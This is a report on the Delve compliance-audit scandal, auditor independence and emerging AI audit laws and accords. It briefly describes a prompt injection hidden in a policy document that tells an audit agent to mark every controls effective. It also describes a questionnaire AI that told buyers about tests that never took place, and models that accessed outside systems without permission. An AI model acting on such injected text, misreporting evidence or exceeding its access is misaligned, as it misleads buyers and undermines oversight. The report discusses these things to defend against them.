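DeepDelver is not a neutral witness. The author admits to adopting policies that the company knew were inaccurate, and to keeping quiet when Delve's software gave a prospective customer false answers. But the group published the files, so anyone can repeat the text searches. Its claims about the reports' wording are therefore stronger than its claims about what Delve's managers knew or intended.

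### Delve's denial and what followed

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company provides software and draft reports, while independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It also says that shared wording is normal when companies adopt the same controls, and that Delve's minutes and policies are templates for customers to edit.

This explains the shared descriptions of controls, but not why drafts contained test results for companies that had not yet described themselves. Delve's better argument is that the leaked files were drafts. If auditors later ran their own tests and replaced the prefilled results, the signed reports could be sound. An investigator could settle this by comparing the drafts with the signed reports and reading the auditors' working papers, which should record who ran each test and when.

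Kaushik later apologised in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and acknowledged that Delve had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. The company said it was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, halting any automation that interacted with audits, and offering customers free repeat audits. It also said that an attacker had bought its product under false pretences and stolen internal data, including the spreadsheet. In a December email that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik had blamed human error for making the spreadsheet public. Both accounts could be true, but neither bears on whether the reports were accurate.

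The startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that three customers, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced moves to rival platforms. These decisions don't establish fraud, since a business partner may leave only to protect its own reputation. Another customer, Scape, said in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls operated independently of Delve. That may well be true, because a company can have good security and a worthless report, but its customers would then need other evidence of that security.

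WeMoral reports that plaintiffs filed a class action naming Delve in a federal court in California on 21 April 2026. *Mercor Data Breach*, by Hausfeld, a law firm for the plaintiffs, describes a suit filed in the same court that day over the theft of about four terabytes of data from the AI recruiting company Mercor. If this is the same suit, it is mainly about Mercor's security. Either way, filing a complaint does not establish that Delve's reports were false.

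### Who could have noticed

Delve first asked DeepDelver's company for $15,000 and eventually accepted $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into a company's systems. The price was an early warning, because even if both audits were free, it would pay the testers only $30 an hour. According to DeepDelver, the company received an automated scan instead of the test.

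Companies that received the reports could have noticed the mismatched conclusion about cyber insurance by reading them, but DeepDelver says many large buyers never opened them. Stricter buyers asked for the penetration-test report and the latest risk assessment, and several sales collapsed because the seller had nothing genuine to send. The bank should likewise pick a few claims in any audit report from the support firm and ask for the records behind them.

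A buyer with only one report could not see that hundreds of others had the same conclusions. Delve, the audit firms, or a large buyer that collects reports from many suppliers could have compared the reports. DeepDelver's comparison needed little more than a text search.

Peer review, in which accountants examine another accounting firm's work, should also catch copied audits. AICPA requires firms in its programme to be reviewed once every three years, which is a long time in this market. Delve gained more than 1,700 customers within about three years of its founding. It is not an accounting firm, so the programme covers only the auditors its customers used.

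On 1 February 2026, several weeks before the allegations, AICPA's journal published an article warning that promises of "fast and easy" audits threatened the credibility of SOC reports. In April it published an article on the ethical risks of working with companies that sell audit tools.

In May, the AICPA told peer reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewers should ask how a firm uses outside platforms, whether its timetables are reasonable and whether it adapts each audit to the client. If the risk seems high, they may select about five audits from different partners and compare them with each other and with earlier reports. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are identical, they may classify the audits as "nonconforming", meaning the audits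 don't meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its completed work. AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of such reviews early, starting on 1 June.

Reviewing five audits is enough to expose a firm that copies everything. But reviewers can recognise a copy only if they have at least two to compare. If half of a firm's audits are copies, a random sample of five has an 81% chance of including at least two copies. If a fifth are copies, the chance is only 26%. Software could compare all of the firm's reports, but a dishonest firm could have a language model reword each one. Reviewers therefore also need to trace some conclusions back to the original evidence.

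### Testing the feed behind a dashboard

Delve also sold continuous monitoring. DeepDelver says most of Delve's connections to other software were only forms for uploading screenshots, while Delve says it supports more than 120 automated integrations. Delve's customers could also publish a "trust page" listing their security measures. DeepDelver says this page was complete before the customer had done any work and listed data-recovery drills that never happened.

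A dashboard is just another document unless someone tests the data feed behind it. The support firm might show the bank a green tick beside "filter on", but that tick could be based on several kinds of evidence.

| What produces the tick | What could be wrong | How the bank could test it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee accepts a template policy | The filter may not exist | Ask for the filter's log from a date the bank chooses |
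| An employee uploads a screenshot | Someone may have switched off the filter since | Ask when the tick expires |
| A program reads the filter's setting | The filter may be on but fail under load | Stop the filter on a test server and see whether the tick changes |
| A program sends a known attack every hour | The program may have stopped running | Stop the program and see whether the dashboard reports missing data |

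The third kind of evidence would not have revealed the two-second timeout that let 1,900 conversations through unscreened, because the filter's setting was still "on". The fourth might not have revealed it either, if the filter happened to respond in time whenever the program sent its attack. The firm should therefore count unscreened conversations as well as check the setting.

The bank can test the whole chain by having an engineer switch off the filter on one test server without warning the people who run the dashboard. If the tick is still green after the next scheduled check, the dashboard doesn't reliably reflect the filter's state. The bank should repeat the test every few months, because a software update can accidentally break the connection between the filter and the dashboard.

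### AI agents that collect or judge evidence

WeMoral quotes Delve's website as promising AI agents that "take screenshots, write reports, and perform validation of your evidence for you". Using one system for all three jobs is risky because a mistake in collecting the evidence can pass straight into the report.

According to DeepDelver, Delve's tool for answering buyers' security questionnaires answered about 70% of the questions. But it based its answers on the company's policies, so it told buyers about a penetration test and regular backup drills that had never taken place. Kaushik cites the same 70% as evidence that the AI worked, but the figure includes false answers as well as true ones.

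Delve's AI assistant may have judged the evidence better than the auditors did. DeepDelver says the assistant called the evidence on the platform insufficient more than half of the time, yet the company still passed its audit. Even accurate warnings don't help if nobody has to act on them, so when an AI agent rejects a piece of evidence, the control should stay unconfirmed until a named person overrides the decision and records a reason.

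An auditor can measure an agent's reliability by planting faulty evidence, such as a genuine screenshot from the wrong month, a log from another server, or an approval signed by someone who had already left the company. The arithmetic is the same as for sampled records, so catching 59 out of 59 planted faults is good evidence that the agent misses fewer than 5% of similar ones. The auditor should also include sound evidence, because an agent that rejects everything would catch all 59 faults too. A new model would need a new test, as in Lupo and colleagues' method for withdrawing outdated evidence about AI auditors.

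The company under audit may also attack the agent, since it supplies most of the documents the agent reads. Someone could hide a prompt injection in a policy document, telling the agent to mark every control as effective. The auditor should include such documents among the planted faults, give the agent read-only access to the company's systems, and have a person check a random sample of the controls it passes.

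Human auditors remain responsible for the opinion they sign. Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, told the journal that some firms rely too heavily on outside platforms without applying the professional judgment the standards require.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The support firm chooses its auditor, pays the fee and proposes the scope. An auditor who bluntly reports the missing filter may lose next year's work to one who leaves the filter out of the scope. Professional rules and the fear of losing a licence discourage such omissions, but losing a client is the more immediate risk.

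A compliance platform can make this pressure much stronger. If it refers 300 customers a year to one audit firm and each pays $2,000, a firm known for failing those customers risks losing $600,000 a year instead of one $2,000 fee. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months used one of two audit firms, although Delve says that customers can choose their own auditor. DeepDelver also says that Delve's staff boasted that no customer had ever failed an audit. Such a record gives buyers a reason to doubt the audits.

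Zeltser sees a different conflict in AIUC-1, because the company that sets the standard also accredits the auditors, runs the tests and sells the insurance. The insurance partly offsets this conflict, since an insurer that certifies a weak agent may have to pay for the resulting losses. But leniency is still profitable if it brings in more in fees than it adds in expected claims. For example, if it brings in $50,000 in fees and adds a 1% chance of a $1 million claim, the expected cost is only $10,000.

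The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required them to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. About half of the plants, selected at random, stayed under the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

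Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke and dust. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the normal variation between plants.

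This is strong evidence that the usual system corrupted the audits, because the researchers chose which plants got the new one at random. But they changed several things together, so the experiment does not show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without the repeat measurements. Remeasuring smoke is also easier than rechecking an opinion that a company's access rules are "suitable". The support firm's attack success rate is more like a smoke reading, since an outsider can repeat the same attacks on the same version.

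### Remedies and their costs

A certifier or regulator could stop the firm from choosing a lenient auditor by assigning one for each audit at random from a list of qualified auditors. However, few auditors know how to attack an AI agent, so a draw from a general list could assign a specialist in payroll controls to test for jailbreaks. A short list of AI security specialists would work better. The bank can get part of the benefit without a new institution by naming three auditors in the contract and choosing one itself each year.

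Under pooled funding, companies would pay into a common fund that pays the auditors, so an auditor's fee would no longer depend on the client's satisfaction. But an auditor on a fixed fee earns the most by doing as little work as possible. The Gujarat researchers dealt with this by repeating some of the measurements and paying auditors for accuracy, and an AI audit fund would need to do the same. It would also need a manager whom the largest contributors could not control.

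The hope of a job at the company being audited can influence an auditor, and it is less visible than a fee. Cooling-off periods address this by making auditors wait, perhaps a year, before joining a company they have audited. But the people best able to test AI models often move between developers and evaluation organisations, and a long ban on working for any developer could drive them out of auditing. It would be wiser to restrict only moves to companies they had recently audited.

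Disclosure is cheaper and could start at once. The AEF-1 standard, from a group of outside AI testing organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Useful disclosures for an audit of the support agent would include who paid, who chose the scope, what access the auditor had and whether the firm could block publication. But disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest, and it helps only readers who open the report, which many buyers in DeepDelver's account did not do.

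An oversight body could inspect the auditors. The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to oversee the auditors of public companies. Its inspectors review selected audits for deficiencies and examine a firm's independence and quality controls. A similar body for AI audits could demand working papers, which the bank can't do, and could compare reports across clients.

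Such inspections can be slow. In June 2026, the PCAOB published a report on its 2025 inspection of an audit for a financial year that ended in 2023 (PCAOB, 2026). By then, an AI product would have changed many times. The inspectors could still punish a bad auditor and warn later clients, but that would not protect the customers who had relied on the original report. A new body would also need a law, a budget and standards to enforce, and auditors of AI systems have not yet agreed on those standards.

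Insiders may know that evidence is false long before an inspector arrives. Under the US False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (Smoak, 2026) describes a case that began with a whistleblower. The two companies agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in contracts with the US Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. In October 2026, *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel) reported that the US Justice Department's fraud division would create a programme to encourage tips about business fraud.

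The False Claims Act would not help an employee who knew that the support firm had faked a report for a private bank, because no government money was involved. Stronger protection also has drawbacks, because some accusations are wrong or malicious, and a public leak can hurt bystanders. The Delve files, for example, contained customers' signatures and network diagrams. A confidential channel to someone with the power to inspect the records would avoid much of this harm. The bank could set up a modest version by giving the firm's staff and auditors a contact outside the firm and making it a breach of contract to retaliate against anyone who used that contact.

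## Laws and voluntary commitments that call for continuing evidence

The bank can demand evidence from the support firm by contract. It has much less power over a large model provider, and most of the people an AI system might harm have no contract with any of these companies. Several laws now require companies to keep evidence current, which also benefits people without a contract, but few require an outsider to check it.

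### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and places its main security duties on the providers of high-risk systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a system to count as high-risk. The system can serve a listed purpose in an area such as education, employment or law enforcement, or it can be part of a product, such as a medical device, for which another EU law already requires an outside assessment.

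The support agent is probably not high-risk, because answering questions about accounts and refunding small fees are not listed purposes. Judging whether someone is creditworthy is a listed purpose, so if the bank began using the agent to assess loan applicants, the bank itself would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties.

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must take suitable measures against data poisoning, inputs designed to mislead the model and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't set an acceptable attack success rate, so the limit has to come from technical standards or the provider's own judgment.

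Article 72 requires the provider to write a monitoring plan, then collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. A nightly attack test would fit well into such a plan, though the Act doesn't prescribe one. The Act also requires the provider to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and normally to report a serious incident within 15 days.

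National authorities can demand the technical documentation and the data the provider used to train and test the system. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the level of cybersecurity it tested for, but the Act gives customers no general right to inspect the monitoring data.

Before offering a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the requirements. Providers of biometric systems may do this assessment themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant European standards or common specifications. Otherwise, a government-approved assessment organisation, called a notified body, must examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation. For all other listed purposes, the provider does the assessment itself.

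For AI in a regulated product, the provider follows the product's existing procedure and adds the Act's requirements. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this approach neglects risks specific to AI. The Act classifies a product's AI as high-risk only if the older product law requires an outside assessment, so a new danger from the AI doesn't change the classification. The Act currently requires no assessment for AI in vehicles. The researchers work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves assessors and might gain from more outside assessment, but the gaps they describe follow from the Act's text.

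A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Suppose the firm sells a version of its agent that scores loan applicants. If the first assessment covered monthly retraining within stated limits, the firm can retrain every month without another assessment. If the model provider unexpectedly replaced the model, the firm would need a new assessment only if the replacement affected compliance. The firm must test the new model to find out, so it should repeat its attack tests after every such change, as ETSI TS 104 008 already requires.

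None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) describes an amendment that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date generally escapes the duties until its design changes significantly, which gives a provider some reason to delay a redesign.

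### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models already apply. They are strictest for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of these models to evaluate them, including with attack tests, to report serious incidents, and to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The support firm's model provider may well be one of these companies.

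The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turns these duties into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. Under the Safety and Security chapter, signatories have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, as well as running their own tests. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early on and found none. The second exception is reasonable while few people can do this work, but it also gives providers a reason not to search hard.

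Signatories review their overall safety framework at least once a year. They also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and update it when they have reason to think the report's case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Such reasons could include further training, access to new tools, more computing power per answer or a serious incident. For their most capable models, they update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

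These triggers suit AI better than a fixed annual date, because a new payment tool can make an attack much more harmful overnight. But the full reports go to the AI Office, so the bank would see a summary at most.

### US state laws

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. California and New York passed similar laws earlier, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that those laws do not require annual audits. Developers in those states mainly have to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents.

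Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit duty applies to frontier-model developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

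These developers must also publish a safety framework that covers cybersecurity and the risks of using their models internally, and update it every year. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill also requires a report before the release of any new or substantially modified frontier model, and sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. The state's emergency agency receives regular summaries of the developer's internal risk assessments. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

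A compliance audit can confirm that a developer followed the law and its own framework. If the developer promises quarterly attack tests in its framework, the auditor can check that they took place, but the tests may still have been weak. The audits are also infrequent. If major models appear about every 110 days, as one estimate suggests, a developer could release three between audits, and only its own reports would cover them until the next audit.

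The penalties are small for companies of this size. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine would be at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue, and the audit could cost more than the fine. Bad publicity may therefore be a stronger reason to comply.

In October 2026, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that had advised legislators on several of these bills, published *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The three states are Illinois, California and Virginia, but only the Illinois law requires anyone to have an audit.

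| Measure | Who has to act | What they must do | Requires audits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Yes |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Convene groups to set standards and procedures for auditors | No |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Join a state register before offering or conducting audits | No |
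| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission | Study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law | No |

If California's standards are ready by 2028, they could improve the Illinois audits. Virginia's legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a nonbinding discussion draft from June 2026, contains a subtitle on transparency and independent verification.

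### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord to incidents at three of these companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments.

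The accord calls for four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, and tries to ensure that the models don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. A committee of independent directors oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

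Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* reproduces the text of the third layer, under which an outside party assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". NIST's test for controls also requires that they produce the desired outcome. A filter that reliably blocks the wrong messages, for example, operates as intended but doesn't produce the desired outcome. The clause doesn't specify how often the outside party returns, what access the company must give or who sees the report.

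The accord is voluntary and gives regulators no new powers, although it says laws may follow. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

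The original text had no deadlines, but the White House and the companies agreed on some at a meeting in early December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
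| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

There is no deadline for completing an audit. The auditors also start a month before the standards they will presumably audit against are in place. Starting early could help them understand the company, but it might also tempt the company to ask them to help write the standards, in which case they would be judging their own work.

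Avani Desai raises this conflict of interest in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). The accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep their promise even if one hired a less demanding auditor than the other. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work.

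Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, including the audits behind AIUC-1. Strict accreditation rules would bring such firms business and could exclude non-profit research groups that are better at attacking models. The criticism is still correct about the text. The Gujarat pollution experiment also gives an independent reason to worry about auditors whom the audited company chooses and pays. Desai acknowledges that assurance firms and technical evaluators have different skills and that neither is automatically qualified to assess everything.

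### The UK roadmap

The UK government's September 2025 roadmap aimed to build a market of trustworthy assessors before requiring anyone to use them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to convene a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors, and to set up an £11 million innovation fund. The roadmap does not require companies to undergo audits.

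The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. The bank should look for a newer statement before relying on the roadmap as a guide to current plans, although the label doesn't mean the policy has been withdrawn.

### Whether to require outside checks

Supporters of mandatory checks argue that self-reporting is weak because a developer that publishes bad results may lose sales. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. A legal duty also still applies when it becomes inconvenient, whereas a signatory can leave the White House accord without penalty.

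Cost is a serious objection for small companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their most limited audit would cost a startup with $3 million in revenue 10% to 20% of that revenue, but would cost a company with $500 million in revenue at most 0.12%. Desai also warns that smaller firms may be unable to afford a demanding process. The revenue threshold in Illinois largely meets this objection, but it would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. Cheaper duties, such as keeping version records and reporting incidents, could reasonably apply to both small and large companies.

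Auditors have not agreed on how many attacks to run or what result is good enough, so a law that set those numbers now would probably get some of them wrong. Opponents can also argue that this makes it too early to require audits, but developers have little reason to pay for better standards if they never need an audit. The 18 months between the signing of the Illinois law and its first audits are a sensible compromise, provided someone uses the time to write the standards. Legislators could also require access and publication first, and set pass marks once auditors have more results to compare.

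False reassurance is harder to prevent, and a bad audit can be worse than none if customers stop asking questions. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, warns that badly designed assessments could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most or protect companies more than the public. According to the paper, a good assessment starts from the harm and works back to what the assessor should examine. The Illinois framework focuses on catastrophic risk, so even an excellent audit under that law might give the bank no information about leaked account balances.

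The group's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audit reports on their websites. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it. An AI law with an unclear definition of "substantially modified" could have the same problem.

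Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes well beyond the accord. It proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Unlike annual auditors, evaluators inside a company could follow changes as they happen, but they might come to depend on the goodwill of the people they watch.

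Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic could afford compliance costs that would stop a new competitor, and would know the rules well if it had helped write them. But Amodei's plan would also let officials delay Anthropic's own models, which could hurt the company. The accord is open to a similar charge, because its signatories choose their own auditors and meet to develop the standards. Under either approach, capture would be less likely if the companies' competitors and customers had a say in the standards and someone other than the companies assigned the auditors.
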